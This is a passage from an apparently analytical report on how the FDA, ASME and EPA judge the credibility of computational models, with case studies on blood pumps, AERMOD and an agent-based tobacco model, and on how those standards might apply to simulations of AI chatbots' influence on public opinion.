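| Task of the model | Choose the worst conditions for testing | The same, and predict damage at two untested conditions |
| Blood damage measured | At all the conditions the model selected, plus one | At three of the five conditions |
| Use of the measurements | Direct evidence about the pump | Direct evidence at three conditions, and validation of the model for the other two |
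| Influence of the model | Lower, because measurements also inform the decision | High |

The case study rates the consequence of a wrong decision about the assist device as high, because a patient might need surgery or a replacement pump. The model's influence is also high, so the model risk is 5 and the manufacturer would aim for the top of each credibility scale. The bypass pump supports a patient for hours rather than months, and much of the evidence comes from measurements. If a manufacturer rated both influence and consequence as medium, the risk would be 3, and the middle of each scale would be a reasonable goal. Several test samples might be enough, with a comparison that accounts for uncertainty in either the model's results or the measurements.

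To reach that level, the engineers estimated the numerical error in both the flow and the blood damage calculations, and checked the damage calculation against published benchmarks. They validated the flow predictions by photographing particles moving through the pump in a fluid that imitates blood. They validated the damage predictions by running pig or human blood through the pump and through an already approved assist device, whose damage level they took as the acceptable limit. They repeated each experiment five times per condition. They estimated the uncertainty of the predictions with a Monte Carlo method, which runs the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs.

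Even so, the evidence fell short. At the first tested condition, damage was acceptable after allowing for uncertainty. At the second and third, both the measurements and the model left open the possibility that damage exceeded the limit. The study accepted the prediction for one of the untested conditions and rejected the other as insufficiently credible. The accepted prediction assumes that the model's error there would be similar to its error at the first condition, which had given the most reassuring result. A sceptical reviewer could ask why the second or third condition was not the better guide. More modelling would not have resolved the doubt at those two conditions, because it lay partly in the measurements. The study suggests animal tests and a direct comparison with a pump already on the market.

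Goodin and Taskin also describe a model of blood flow in a heart with an implanted assist device. The consequence is again high, but the influence is low because engineers used the model to choose pump speeds during design, with animal studies and clinical trials to follow. That gives a risk of 3. The team checked the software on two textbook flows, where the largest error was below 2.4%, and ran six validation experiments with different heart rates, pumping strengths and pump speeds. Agreement was best in the middle of the range and worst at high pump speed. The team judged this evidence sufficient for medium risk, although some factors did not reach the top level. If the company had dropped the later trials, the same model with the same evidence would have been inadequate.

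The damage formula remains a weak point. Dirkes (2026) tested several models on the FDA's pump and nozzle. Power-law models based on stress, like the formula above, gave results that differed from the measured damage by several orders of magnitude. A model of how cell membranes stretch and leak through pores gave results within the spread of the measurements on both devices. The case study's comparison with a marketed pump avoids part of this problem. If engineers use the same formula for both pumps, the constant A cancels out of the ratio, though an error in β does not. The FDA (2026) has published its measurements from the two devices so that modellers can find such faults before they begin assessing a specific product.

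### When the evidence falls short

A manufacturer that misses a goal can collect more evidence for the same use, for instance by measuring blood damage at the two untested conditions, or improve the model and test it again. It can also keep the model unchanged and add other evidence to the decision, which lowers the model's influence and therefore the required rigour. The FDA's 2025 draft on AI in drug regulation includes these options and adds that a company can introduce controls to reduce the risk or decide that the model is inadequate for its purpose.

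Sometimes the manufacturer can argue that a missed goal does not matter, for instance because a pump's predicted damage is only a tenth of the limit.

The remaining option is to narrow the context of use. The V&V 40 committee built this into its process, and its slides show that a new context changes the risk and therefore the level of evidence required. The assist device's manufacturer could do this in two ways. It could use the model only for the one untested condition where the study accepted its prediction, and measure the damage at the other. This would narrow the model's use without changing the pump's intended use. It could instead restrict the pump to a smaller range of flows and speeds, but this would exclude patients who need the rest of the range.

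Narrowing a model's stated context of use is honest only if the decision changes too. Suppose a company writes that its model will merely "support" a choice of pump speed, then bases the choice on the model alone because no other evidence arrives. The document then understates the model's influence. Viceconti and colleagues describe a related problem with an artificial hip. A team might validate its model against strain in a synthetic bone and then simulate years of walking, but misjudge how many steps patients take or how dense their bones are. The model could be credible for the written context of use even though that context misrepresents the patients. Meeting every goal in V&V 40 would not reveal the mistake, because the goals depend on the written context.

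### The FDA's guidance of 2023

V&V 40 was written with bench tests in mind. These suit some models, such as those that predict how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, because testing the predictions in patients could burn them. Other models represent an individual patient's heart or a whole group of patients, which no laboratory rig can reproduce. The FDA (2024) notes that V&V 40 is difficult to apply to patient-specific models that manufacturers validate with clinical data. Its final guidance of November 2023 therefore keeps the question, context and risk from V&V 40 but allows a wider choice of evidence.

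The process has nine steps. Three define the question, the context of use and the model risk. In the next three, the manufacturer chooses the types of evidence, sets factors and goals for each, and explains why the planned evidence would be sufficient. The FDA recommends that companies bring this plan to the agency for feedback before carrying it out. The last three steps are to collect the evidence, judge whether the actual results are adequate, and write a report on the model's credibility that is separate from the simulation results. Pathmanathan lists eight categories of evidence:

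| Category | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | Tests for errors in the software |
| 2. Model calibration | Fit to the data that the modellers used for tuning |
| 3. Bench test validation | Comparison with independent laboratory data |
| 4. In vivo validation | Comparison with independent animal or clinical data |
| 5. Population-based validation | Comparison of a group of simulated patients with population-level data |
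| 6. Emergent model behaviour | Known phenomena that the model reproduces although nobody built them in |
| 7. Model plausibility | Reasons for accepting the equations, assumptions and inputs |
| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty analysis for the context of use | Estimates of error in the simulations that inform the decision |

The FDA does not rank these categories. It recommends that every submission cover code verification, calculation verification, and either validation or other evidence that the model can reproduce real behaviour, such as calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility. A company could therefore submit a model without comparing it with independent data, although it would have to persuade reviewers that the evidence is enough for the risk. Calibration shows at least that the model can match the data it was tuned to, and failure to do so counts against the model.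 The FDA sees calibration mostly as a complement to validation.

Population-based validation applies when a company simulates a virtual cohort, a set of patients meant to represent the people who will receive a device. Reviewers compare the cohort's results with those of a real population, without checking each simulated patient against a real one. Simulations of public opinion fit this category closely and share its weaknesses. Suppose a chatbot moves young adults' opinions by 8 points and older adults' by 2, and the two groups are equally large, so the average is 5. A simulation that moves everyone by 5 points matches the average but not the spread. A simulation that moves the young by 2 and the old by 8 matches both, but would badly mispredict the effect of aiming the chatbot at the young. Only a comparison within each group would reveal the reversal, so modellers have to know in advance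 which groups matter.

Emergent behaviour gives a different kind of support. If a modeller programs only the electrical behaviour of individual heart cells and the simulated heart develops a known rhythm disorder, that is some evidence that the cells interact realistically. The evidence is weaker the more wrong models would produce the same pattern. In a simulation of rumours, the number of people who have heard a claim will usually rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. Almost any model in which people pass things on produces this curve, so a match is weak evidence that the model is right about why people believe or repeat a claim.

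The 2023 guidance covers physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models, which derive governing equations from knowledge of how a system works. It excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models. For hybrids, such as a physical model with a machine-learning component, Pathmanathan recommends separating the parts as far as possible and assessing the physical part under this guidance. An LLM-simulated population would fall outside the guidance because the model that generates the answers learned from data. Agent-based models with written rules are harder to classify. A rule that a person repeats a claim after hearing it twice describes a mechanism, but it is far less well established than Newton's laws, which Pathmanathan uses to illustrate first principles.

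Even within this scope, the FDA expects that modelling alone will rarely be enough to support the most consequential decisions. When a webinar participant asked whether a company could gain approval for a device in the highest risk class using computational models without clinical testing, Donaldson replied that it was possible in theory but would be "quite challenging" in practice, because influence and consequence would both be at their maximum.

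### Drugs and AI

Drug regulators had developed similar ideas separately. The EMA has a guideline for models that predict how the body absorbs, distributes and eliminates a drug. Viceconti and colleagues point out that its rating of regulatory impact as high, moderate or low combines the weight a simulation carries in a decision with the risk to patients if the simulation is wrong. These two factors correspond to model influence and decision consequence in V&V 40. In the United States, Pathmanathan said in January 2024 that the FDA's drug centre was interested in V&V 40 and had published papers on possible uses, but had not reviewed the device guidance.

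The International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines, then took up the approach. In November 2024 it released a draft of guideline M15, on the use of models in drug development. The draft also begins with a question of interest and a context of use, and it derives model risk from the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug regulation followed in January 2025. Its seven steps closely follow the same order, from the question of interest to a judgement of adequacy, and it applies them to the machine-learning models that the device guidance leaves out. It does not cover AI for drug discovery or office efficiency. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, generally contains recommendations that companies may meet in another way.

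An AI model needs different evidence, however. V&V 40 includes checks on equations and meshes, but a trained model has no governing equations to check. Viceconti and colleagues argue that such models are never truly validated, because their credibility comes only from having predicted correctly so far and can fade when conditions change. They cite an earlier FDA proposal on AI in medical devices to support continuous testing. The 2025 draft accordingly asks companies to describe their training and test data and, where a model's performance could change, to plan how to maintain its credibility over its life.

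If a team validates a simulated population built on a commercial language model, the provider may replace the model a few months later. Under V&V 40, evidence for one version of the software would not automatically apply to the next, so the team would need either to keep the old version or to repeat the validation. A regulator who wanted to rely on the simulation for several years would have to pay for repeated validation.

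### Verifying an agent-based model

Viceconti and colleagues also considered whether V&V 40 could apply to agent-based models, which medical researchers use to simulate cells and bacteria. They divide a model's prediction error into three parts:

observed value − predicted value = data error + knowledge error + numerical error

Data error comes from faulty or variable measurements, knowledge error from mistaken or incomplete ideas about how the system works, and numerical error from approximate calculation. Validation is mainly meant to reveal knowledge error, but it can do so only if the data errors average out to zero and the numerical error is much smaller than the knowledge error, which is why verification comes first. Viceconti and colleagues also assume that the knowledge error stays fairly constant over a range of inputs and grows smoothly outside it. Without this assumption, a good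 match at a few tested points is weak evidence that the model is accurate between or beyond them.

They conclude that agent-based models could meet these conditions and that V&V 40 can readily apply, though they advise some caution. This may be right for models of cells, but simulations of social influence are likely to violate at least two of the conditions. Survey answers can be wrong in the same direction for everyone, and then the data errors do not average out. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful where people pass messages to each other. Suppose each person who hears a rumour passes it on to R others on average. If R is 0.8, one starting person leads to about 5 hearers in total, because 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. Above 1, the rumour can reach a large part of the population. Overestimating R by 0.1 therefore causes a small error in the predicted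 total when R is 0.5 and a very large one when R is 0.95, so validating a model at values of R far below 1 gives little assurance about its predictions close to 1.

Verification is also less straightforward, because agent-based models usually have no exact solution and contain deliberate randomness, so two correct runs can give different answers. A team that included Viceconti and Pappalardo adapted the methods to UISS-TB, a simulator of the human immune system's response to tuberculosis, by treating the two problems separately. They first fixed the random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers, so that identical inputs should give identical results. They could then check that they did, shorten the time step to see whether the output settled, look for abrupt jumps in the output curves, and vary the inputs to find values that caused implausible behaviour.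 Next they varied the seed and examined how widely the results spread and how many runs the averages needed to become stable. They reported that the procedure could identify and measure the simulator's numerical errors.

Modelers can easily underestimate how many runs a simulation needs. Suppose the result of a simulated election varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the average is 4 divided by the square root of the number of runs, so it is 1 point with 16 runs and 0.2 points with 400. A regulator looking for an effect of half a point could easily miss it with 16 runs, or find one that does not exist. More runs improve only the estimate of the model's own average, so a model with the wrong rules would still converge on the wrong number.

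Most of these tests carry over to opinion simulations that use written rules, but they are harder to apply to LLM-simulated populations. Researchers can pay for repeated runs, but commercial providers do not always let users fix the seed, and the same prompt can produce different answers. There is also no time step to shorten, since the agents exchange whole messages. The closest equivalent would be to reword the prompts, reorder the conversations and change the number of agents, then check whether the conclusion holds. If a rewording that should make no difference moves the simulated population by as much as the persuasive chatbot does, the simulation cannot measure the chatbot's effect.

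## The EPA's rules and guidance for regulatory models

The FDA usually reviews a model as evidence about one company's product, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies the same few models to many factories. The EPA models lakes, aquifers and the open air, which no laboratory can fully reproduce. It has two main documents on judging such models. *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009) covers all kinds of environmental models and is not legally binding. The Guideline on Air Quality Models is a federal regulation that specifies the models applicants for certain permits must use.

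### The life cycle of a model

In 2007 the National Research Council, which advised the US government on scientific questions, published *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making*. The review recommended that the EPA evaluate a model throughout its life, not only before its first use. In writing the 2009 guidance, the EPA drew on this review, peer-reviewed literature, its own white papers and reports by its Science Advisory Board.

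The EPA divides a model's life into development, evaluation and application. Suppose a state wants to control algae in a lake and needs to know how much farms must cut their phosphorus runoff. During development, the modellers decide which processes matter, write them as equations, turn the equations into code and calibrate the model. During evaluation, they and outside reviewers judge whether the model's results are good enough to support the decision. During application, the state runs the model for different cuts in runoff and explains the model's limits to the farmers and others affected. An unexpected result at this stage can lead the modellers to return to their equations.

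Each model also has an application niche, the EPA's term for the conditions under which using the model is scientifically defensible. If the modellers worked only with deep lakes, a shallow lake where the wind stirs old phosphorus up from the mud is outside the model's niche. NASA's engineers also used Crater outside its niche when they applied it to the foam that hit Columbia.

Evaluation includes corroboration, which is the EPA's word for validation. It also includes sensitivity analysis and uncertainty analysis, which people often confuse. Sensitivity analysis shows how much the results change when an input or assumption changes. Uncertainty analysis shows how far the results could be wrong, given how uncertain the inputs are. Suppose a 10% rise in the phosphorus entering the lake raises the predicted algae by 10%, while a 10% error in the rate at which phosphorus sinks changes the prediction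 by only 3%. The prediction is more sensitive to the incoming phosphorus. But if the state has measured the incoming phosphorus to within 2%, and the sinking rate could be wrong by 50%, the first contributes an error of about 2% and the second about 15% (50% × 0.3), so the state should spend its money on measuring the sinking rate.

The EPA expects a model's total uncertainty to be lowest at some intermediate level of detail. Each process that modellers add reduces the error from leaving things out, but also adds inputs that somebody has to measure or guess. For example, giving each agent in a simulation of public opinion a circle of friends makes the model more realistic, but requires friendship data that may not exist.

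The EPA recommends independent peer review, preferably with some of it during development, when the model is easier to change. After the state has acted, the agency recommends a post-audit, monitoring the lake to see whether it responded as the model predicted. The EPA accepts that it cannot afford to do this for every model and suggests concentrating on those in common use. If the farms cut less than they promised, or the following years were unusually wet, the forecast could be wrong even though the model was sound. The auditor therefore has to rerun the model with the actual cuts and weather before concluding that the model was wrong.

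### How much evaluation is enough

The EPA takes what it calls a graded approach, putting more effort into evaluation when more is at stake. The 2007 committee proposed that the agency write an evaluation plan for every regulatory model, suited to the model's use. The EPA's *Model Evaluation* page repeats the committee's four considerations, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Consideration | Lighter evaluation | Heavier evaluation |
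|---|---|---|
| Scientific complexity | One equation for dilution in a river | A linked model of weather, chemistry and transport |
| Potential to set a precedent | A method that regulators have used for years | First use of a method that later applicants will copy |
| Earlier evaluations | Recent tests at similar sites | Tests under different conditions |
| Impact of the decision | Choosing where to take water samples | Setting emission limits for an industry |

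Some plans would be short and others extensive, but the committee wanted each to describe at least the model's intended uses, the data for running and testing it, and the events that would trigger a major revision or a search for a different model.

NASA and ASME let a project read a level off a grid of influence and consequence, whereas the EPA lists factors to be weighed by judgement, including precedent, which neither grid contains. The first simulation that a regulator accepts as support for an AI influence threshold would probably become the pattern for later ones, which is a reason to evaluate it more strictly than the decision it supports would otherwise require.

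The guidance is still in use, though it predates LLM-simulated populations. The EPA's page for it, last updated on 25 March 2026, provides the March 2009 text and lists no successor. An EPA office can skip a recommended step without breaking a rule, but its critics can cite the recommendation against it.

### The argument that validation is impossible

The EPA's preference for the word "corroboration" relates to a dispute among earth scientists. In the early 1990s, governments were using groundwater models to plan the disposal of nuclear waste, and officials described models as "verified" and "validated." Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They defined the words strictly, so that verifying a model means establishing that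 it is true, and calling it valid means that it has no known flaws and is reliable.

Part of their argument is that a correct prediction does not prove a model right. A modeller may reason that if the model is right, the water in the test wells will stand at a certain height. If the modeller then finds the water at that height and concludes that the model is right, this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a wrong model could have given the same prediction.

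Two groundwater models can match the same well measurements and still make different predictions. Under steady conditions, the height of the water table between two rivers depends on the ratio of how much rain soaks in to how easily water moves through the ground. One model assumes that 100 millimetres of rain a year soaks into fairly tight ground. Another assumes 200 millimetres and ground that lets water through twice as easily. The ratio is the same, so both models match the water level in every well. But in the second model, twice as much water moves through the ground, and it moves twice as fast. If the first model predicts that a leak will reach the river in 40 years, the second predicts 20, and the well measurements can't show which is correct. Oreskes and colleagues call such results non-unique.

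The other part is that natural systems are never closed. An unmapped crack in the rock can change the outcome, and so can a future event such as a farmer drilling a new well. Agreement with observations can still confirm a model, but only partly. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that people can evaluate models only relative to each other, that their predictions always remain open to question, and that models are mainly useful for thinking, such as working out which measurement would be most informative.

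Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that ecologists variously called validation essential, possible and impossible. He proposed a less strict definition, under which validation means only that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, not that it is true. NASA and ASME use the word in roughly this sense. In its 2009 guidance, the EPA keeps "verification" for checks of the code, calls the whole process "evaluation", and prefers "corroboration" to "validation" because "corroboration" implies that a model is useful, not that it is true.

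The new word only answers the logical objection from Oreskes and colleagues. Both groundwater modellers could call their models corroborated, and the state would still not know whether it had 20 years or 40. To choose between the models, the state needs a different kind of measurement, such as the age of the water in the wells, because older water means slower flow. The EPA recommends tests of this type, which it calls diagnostic evaluations, in its air quality rules. They check single processes inside a model to build confidence that its predictions are "accurate for the right reasons".

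Whether a model is mainly useful for helping people think is harder to settle, because a regulator has to act on a number. If a company wants to build a factory, nobody can measure its pollution before it is built, and without a model the agency would have to guess. I find this argument for relying on models strong where the agency soon learns whether it was right, as it does with factories, and weak for a waste store that has to hold for thousands of years. Forecasts of how AI systems will change public opinion fall somewhere between the two. The outcome would arrive within years, but people might not agree on what had caused it.

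### Binding rules for air quality

Under the Clean Air Act, a company that wants to build a large new source of pollution in an area with acceptable air must show that the air will stay acceptable. Congress required the EPA to specify "with reasonable particularity" which models such applicants use. The EPA does this in the Guideline on Air Quality Models, first issued in 1978 and now Appendix W to Part 51 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current version, the EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024), explains that the agency always seeks the most accurate model but also wants consistency, so that agencies and the public have a common basis for setting emission limits. Without a common model, each applicant could choose whichever one predicted the least pollution.

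Under the Guideline's own graded approach, an applicant normally starts with a screening model, which deliberately assumes bad conditions, such as the worst plausible weather, and so tends to overestimate pollution. If even this estimate is within the limits, the applicant can usually stop there. Otherwise, the applicant must use a refined model with detailed local data or accept controls on the factory. A developer could screen AI systems in a similar way only if it knew that its simulated people were easier to persuade than real ones.

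For most refined work within 50 kilometres, the preferred model is AERMOD, which the EPA adopted in November 2005. It belongs to the family of Gaussian plume models. In the simplest of these, the concentration at ground level directly downwind of a chimney is:

C = Q / (π × u × σy × σz) × exp(−H² / 2σz²)

Here Q is the amount of pollutant emitted per second, u is the wind speed and H is the height of the plume. σy and σz describe how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically when it reaches that point. AERMOD refines this model to account for hills, nearby buildings and turbulence in the lower atmosphere.

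Since C is proportional to Q, an agency can work backwards from a concentration limit to an emission limit. If the model predicts 300 micrograms per cubic metre for a chimney emitting 100 grams a second, and the rules allow the chimney to add only 200, it may emit about 67 grams a second. A regulator who derived an AI influence threshold from a simulation would do the same kind of calculation, though the relationship probably wouldn't be linear.

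### How a model becomes preferred

To list a model as preferred, the EPA requires a scientific peer review and a performance evaluation against measured air quality. The model must also meet six conditions. It must run on a common type of computer, have full documentation, come with a complete set of test data, and be usable by staff at a typical state agency. Its documentation must include a robust comparison with air measurements or with established techniques. Its developer must make the source code available, and neither the model nor the code may be proprietary. A simulated population that runs on a commercial language model would fail the last condition even if it were accurate.

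Perry and colleagues (2005) tested AERMOD on 17 sets of field data. The EPA cites this study in the Guideline. The sets cover flat and hilly land, towns and countryside, and releases from tall chimneys and from near the ground. In some, researchers released a measured amount of gas and sampled the air downwind. At Prairie Grass in Nebraska in 1956, for example, they released sulphur dioxide just above a mown field and collected samples along arcs from 50 to 800 metres away. Other sets contain months of readings from monitors around a power station. With few exceptions, AERMOD did better than the other regulatory models in the comparison. AERMOD's developers had used some of these sets while building the model, so the remaining sets are the stronger test.

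Air quality limits mostly concern the highest concentrations, and the EPA's protocol for comparing models therefore concentrates on peaks. A single highest reading depends too much on chance, so the protocol uses a smoothed version called the robust highest concentration:

RHC = X₂₆ + (M − X₂₆) × ln((3 × 26 − 1) / 2)

X₂₆ is the 26th-highest value and M is the average of the 25 values above it. The logarithm is about 3.65. If the 26th-highest reading at a monitor is 100 and the 25 above it average 130, the robust highest concentration is 100 + 30 × 3.65, or about 210. The evaluators then calculate the same figure from each model's predictions and find the fractional bias, which is the difference between the observed and predicted figures divided by their average. If model A gives 180 and model B gives 300, model A's bias is 30 / 195, or about 0.15, and model B's is −90 / 255, or about −0.35.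 Evaluators combine these scores across different averaging periods and weather conditions, and they resample the data to see whether the gap between two models could be due to chance.

Model A does better in this comparison, but it predicts less pollution than the monitor recorded, which is the dangerous direction of error. The EPA considers the direction of error separately, at least where no preferred model exists. When an applicant uses a model to show that a new factory stays below a limit, the model should not be biased towards underestimates. When a plan uses a model only to estimate the relative effect of emission cuts, the agency worries about overestimates instead. A test of whether an AI system stays below an influence threshold resembles the factory case, and an average error that ignores direction would hide whether the model underestimates influence, which the regulator most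 needs to know.

Matching observed peaks has another weakness as evidence, because a model can predict the highest concentration correctly but put it in the wrong hour or place. The EPA accepts some of this error because turbulence makes individual hours unpredictable, and it calls this part of the uncertainty irreducible. The agency also acknowledges that its evaluation data are limited, so it gives weight to peer review and to checks of the code and of individual processes.

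### Changing or replacing a preferred model

Once the EPA has listed a model, an applicant who uses it as specified does not have to evaluate it again. This saves much work, but it also settles by regulation a question that Oreskes and colleagues consider permanently open. The EPA compensates by restricting changes to the model. If a user changes a preferred model in a way that alters its concentration estimates, it loses its preferred status, and the user must justify it as an alternative.

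An alternative model needs approval from the EPA's regional office, which must first obtain the agreement of the agency's Model Clearinghouse, a central body that keeps such decisions consistent. There are three routes:

- The applicant shows that the alternative is practically the same as the preferred model, with the relevant results within 2%.
- The applicant shows, with a statistical evaluation against measured air quality, that the alternative performs better than the preferred model for the application in question.
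- No preferred model exists. The alternative then needs a peer review, a theoretical case that it suits the problem, adequate data, evaluations that show no inappropriate bias, and an agreed protocol.

For the second route, the EPA recommends a protocol that both the control agency and the regulated industry accept. Agreeing on the protocol before seeing the results has the same benefit as setting goals in advance under V&V 40. A regulator and an AI developer could do the same for rival simulations of influence, provided they had data to test the simulations against.

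The EPA can also withdraw a model's preferred status. In 2003 it chose CALPUFF as the preferred model for pollution that travels from 50 to several hundred kilometres, and in 2017 it reduced CALPUFF to a screening technique. Since 2018 the agency has put new AERMOD features through a public trial. It releases experimental features as "alpha" options, which applicants may not use for regulatory purposes. A "beta" option has passed peer review and performed better on field data, and applicants can use it with approval as an alternative model. Before 2018 the public usually had only a month or two to examine a change, after the EPA had proposed it.

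The EPA's Administrator signed the latest revision on 20 November 2024. It made all the existing beta options part of the regulatory model. According to the EPA's *2024 Appendix W Final Rule* (2024), it also added better calculations for air over water, a new source type for road traffic, and a new method for estimating how much nitrogen oxide turns into nitrogen dioxide. Older methods for estimating this conversion had overestimated concentrations close to some sources. The revision also changed the advice on accounting for pollution from other sources in the area. The EPA later delayed the start date to 21 March 2025, according to its *Air Modeling* page.

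### What opponents can demand

Changes to the Guideline go through public comment, and anyone affected can petition a federal appeals court to review them. During the latest revision, one commenter objected that the EPA's documents did not make clear which evaluation supported its claim to have corrected the new nitrogen dioxide method's overestimates further downwind. The EPA added an explanation to its technical report. In court, opponents can demand more than an added explanation, as power companies did in *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2001).

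The EPA had ordered power stations in several eastern states to cut nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone in states downwind. It calculated each state's allowance for 2007 by multiplying a fixed emission rate by the amount of fuel it expected the state's power stations to burn that year. It projected the growth in fuel use with the Integrated Planning Model, which simulates how electricity companies meet demand at the lowest cost. If the projected fuel use was too low, the allowance would be too low in the same proportion. The companies pointed out that power stations in some states had already burned more fuel in 1998 than the EPA projected for 2007.

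The court sent the growth projections back because the EPA had not explained why fuel use in those states would be lower in 2007 than it already was. It did not object to the use of a model, even an imperfect one, and it usually rejects a model only if the model bears no rational relationship to the reality it is meant to represent. The EPA kept the projections and explained them more fully, arguing among other things that a state's fuel use rises and falls over the years. In 2004 the same court accepted this explanation in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

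The companies won a better explanation, but the number did not change. Courts judge whether an agency has reasoned properly and leave most questions of accuracy to its experts. A regulator who based an AI influence threshold on a simulation would need a record that shows the assumptions, the reasons for them and an answer to every serious piece of contrary evidence. The case also shows how much opponents depend on data. The companies' strongest argument rested on fuel figures for 1998, which they could compare directly with the projection because both measured the same thing. If nobody had recorded fuel use, they could have argued only that the assumptions seemed implausible, and courts usually defer to the agency on that.

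### Measured air and unmeasured opinions

AERMOD predicts the concentration of a pollutant at a place over a period of time, and a monitor there measures the same quantity. An hourly monitor gives 8,760 readings a year. Researchers can test rival models on the same readings, add new sites, and check predictions after a factory opens. The EPA's rules rely on repeated measurements at almost every step. Without them, an applicant could not show that an alternative model performs better, and no one could show that a beta option is an improvement.

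A simulation of AI influence might predict how far a chatbot shifts a population's political views over six months. Nobody routinely measures that quantity. Opinion polls measure views but do not separate the chatbot's effect from those of news, friends and advertising. Election results are accurate, but the United States has held only 16 presidential elections in the past sixty-odd years, so tuning a model on some of them would leave few to test it. The physics behind the Prairie Grass measurements of 1956 has stayed the same, but AI systems and the ways people use them change from year to year.

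Experiments that randomly assign volunteers to talk to a chatbot are the nearest equivalent to releasing gas over a field. Researchers control the dose, measure the response, and can repeat the procedure with another system or in another country. The Prairie Grass experiment measured gas only a short distance from its source, and chatbot experiments are similarly limited in time, often to a single conversation and a questionnaire straight afterwards. Air quality researchers later added data from towns, hills and tall chimneys, and from monitors that ran for months. The corresponding work for AI influence would be to repeat experiments of different lengths on different groups and share the results, so that every simulation can be tested against the same data.

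## The FDA's agent-based model of tobacco use and its outside review

The FDA has regulated tobacco products in the United States since 2009. Before it changes a rule or pays for an anti-smoking campaign, it needs an estimate of how many people will start smoking, quit or switch products as a result. Its Center for Tobacco Products commissioned an agent-based model from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government contractor. Development began in May 2010. The FDA then asked the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, to review the model. In *Assessing the Use of Agent-Based Models for Tobacco Regulation* (2015), the institute's committee of outside experts advised the agency not to use the model for regulatory decisions, but thought that better agent-based models could help.

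### How opinions turn into smoking

The model is called SnapDragon, short for Social Network Analysis for Policy on Directed Graph Networks. Each agent represents a person with links to other people and an opinion of each tobacco product, from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The opinion combines everything that might attract or repel a smoker, such as looking sophisticated, relieving stress, the smell and the fear of disease.

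Agents adjust their opinions towards those of the people they are linked to, but only if the two opinions are already fairly close. Modellers call this rule bounded confidence, and the largest gap that still allows influence is the agent's tolerance. The update at each step is:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + (1/n) × Σ μᵢⱼ × (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

Here xᵢ is the agent's own opinion, xⱼ is a friend's opinion, μᵢⱼ is the weight the agent gives that friend, and the sum covers the n friends within tolerance. *SnapDragon* (Finley, Moore and colleagues, 2014), a presentation to the FDA's tobacco advisers, illustrates the rule with a person named Pat and three friends. Using invented numbers, suppose Pat's opinion is 0.50 and his tolerance is 0.23, while Albert is at 0.70, Carol at 0.60 and Beth at 0.10. Pat ignores Beth because the gap of 0.40 exceeds his tolerance. If each friend has a weight of 0.05, Albert contributes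 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 and Carol 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. The average is 0.0075, so Pat's new opinion is 0.5075.

Opinions determine behaviour through two thresholds. A non-user starts when their opinion rises above the initiation threshold, and a user quits when their opinion falls below a lower cessation threshold. The gap between the thresholds represents addiction. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, smokers with an opinion of 0.5 keep smoking, while non-smokers with the same opinion don't start.

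The developers represented policies as changes to the thresholds or as extra sources of opinion:

| Policy or event | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| Help with quitting, such as a telephone line | Higher cessation threshold, so people quit while their opinion is still fairly favourable |
| Age limits on sales | Higher initiation threshold for the age group |
| Taxes or bans on indoor smoking | Both thresholds higher |
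| Price discounts | Both thresholds lower |
| Health campaign | A media source with a fixed low opinion, which influences people but never changes |
| Tobacco advertising | A media source with a fixed high opinion |

The FDA first wanted to use SnapDragon to explore how public education campaigns affect the number of smokers. The team also proposed using it to study how people switch between products and to supply starting and quitting rates for other models. In one set of test runs with 250 agents and 10,000 simulations per scenario, help with quitting had little effect when nobody was publicising the harms of tobacco. It had more effect alongside a health campaign, but this effect shrank when tobacco advertising competed with the campaign. Finley and colleagues warned on these slides that the networks were hypothetical and that nobody should infer a policy outcome from them.

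The warning was necessary because some results followed almost directly from the model's rules. In other runs, the developers gave all agents a tolerance of 0.23 and compared a harsh anti-smoking message at 0.15 with a milder one at 0.35. The harsh message could directly influence only people whose opinion was below 0.38, while the milder one reached people up to 0.58. In one network, the harsh message had almost no effect and the milder one lowered the average opinion. If real smokers respond to frightening warnings, an official who relied on this result would choose the wrong campaign. In a second network with the same settings but different random links, the harsh message split the population into two opposed camps.

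### The data behind the parameters

The developers used national figures to tune the initiation thresholds and the strength of addiction until the model's share of smokers was close to the observed level. They chose most other parameters to illustrate how the model behaves. They later added two more, a person's taste for risk and the perceived risk of a product, and did not base their values on data. They also did not use surveys to give agents a realistic mix of ages, incomes and smoking habits, although the Institute of Medicine committee pointed out that such surveys were readily available.

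Data on social influence were much scarcer. Finley and colleagues told the FDA's advisers that a comprehensive test would need opinions, behaviour and friendships in a single data set. Add Health, a national study of adolescents, covered behaviour and possibly friendships, while the National Youth Tobacco Survey covered opinions but not who knew whom. The team therefore added questions about tobacco to a survey that Thomas Valente was running among 1,200 students at five Los Angeles high schools. The survey ran for three years, but it included the new questions only in the last year, so the team could not use them to measure how students' opinions changed.

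In *Opinion-Driven Behavioral Dynamics Model of Tobacco Product Use* (2014), Finley, Moore and colleagues used friendships in one school's senior class to check the model's assumption that young tobacco users tend to associate with each other. They measured how similar friends' smoking habits were, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. They then shuffled the smoking answers among the students 1,000 times to see how often chance produced as much similarity. The standard measure gave 0.11 and three alternatives gave between 0.14 and 0.16. Chance rarely produced figures this high, so the clustering was probably real, but it was weak.

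The test also could not show why friends were similar. Students may take up smoking because their friends smoke, or smokers may choose other smokers as friends. The difference matters for SnapDragon because an education campaign spreads through its network only if friends change each other's minds. The committee noted that earlier research had found signs of both processes in smoking. It considered the school data merely confirmation of a general pattern researchers already knew.

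### The committee's framework

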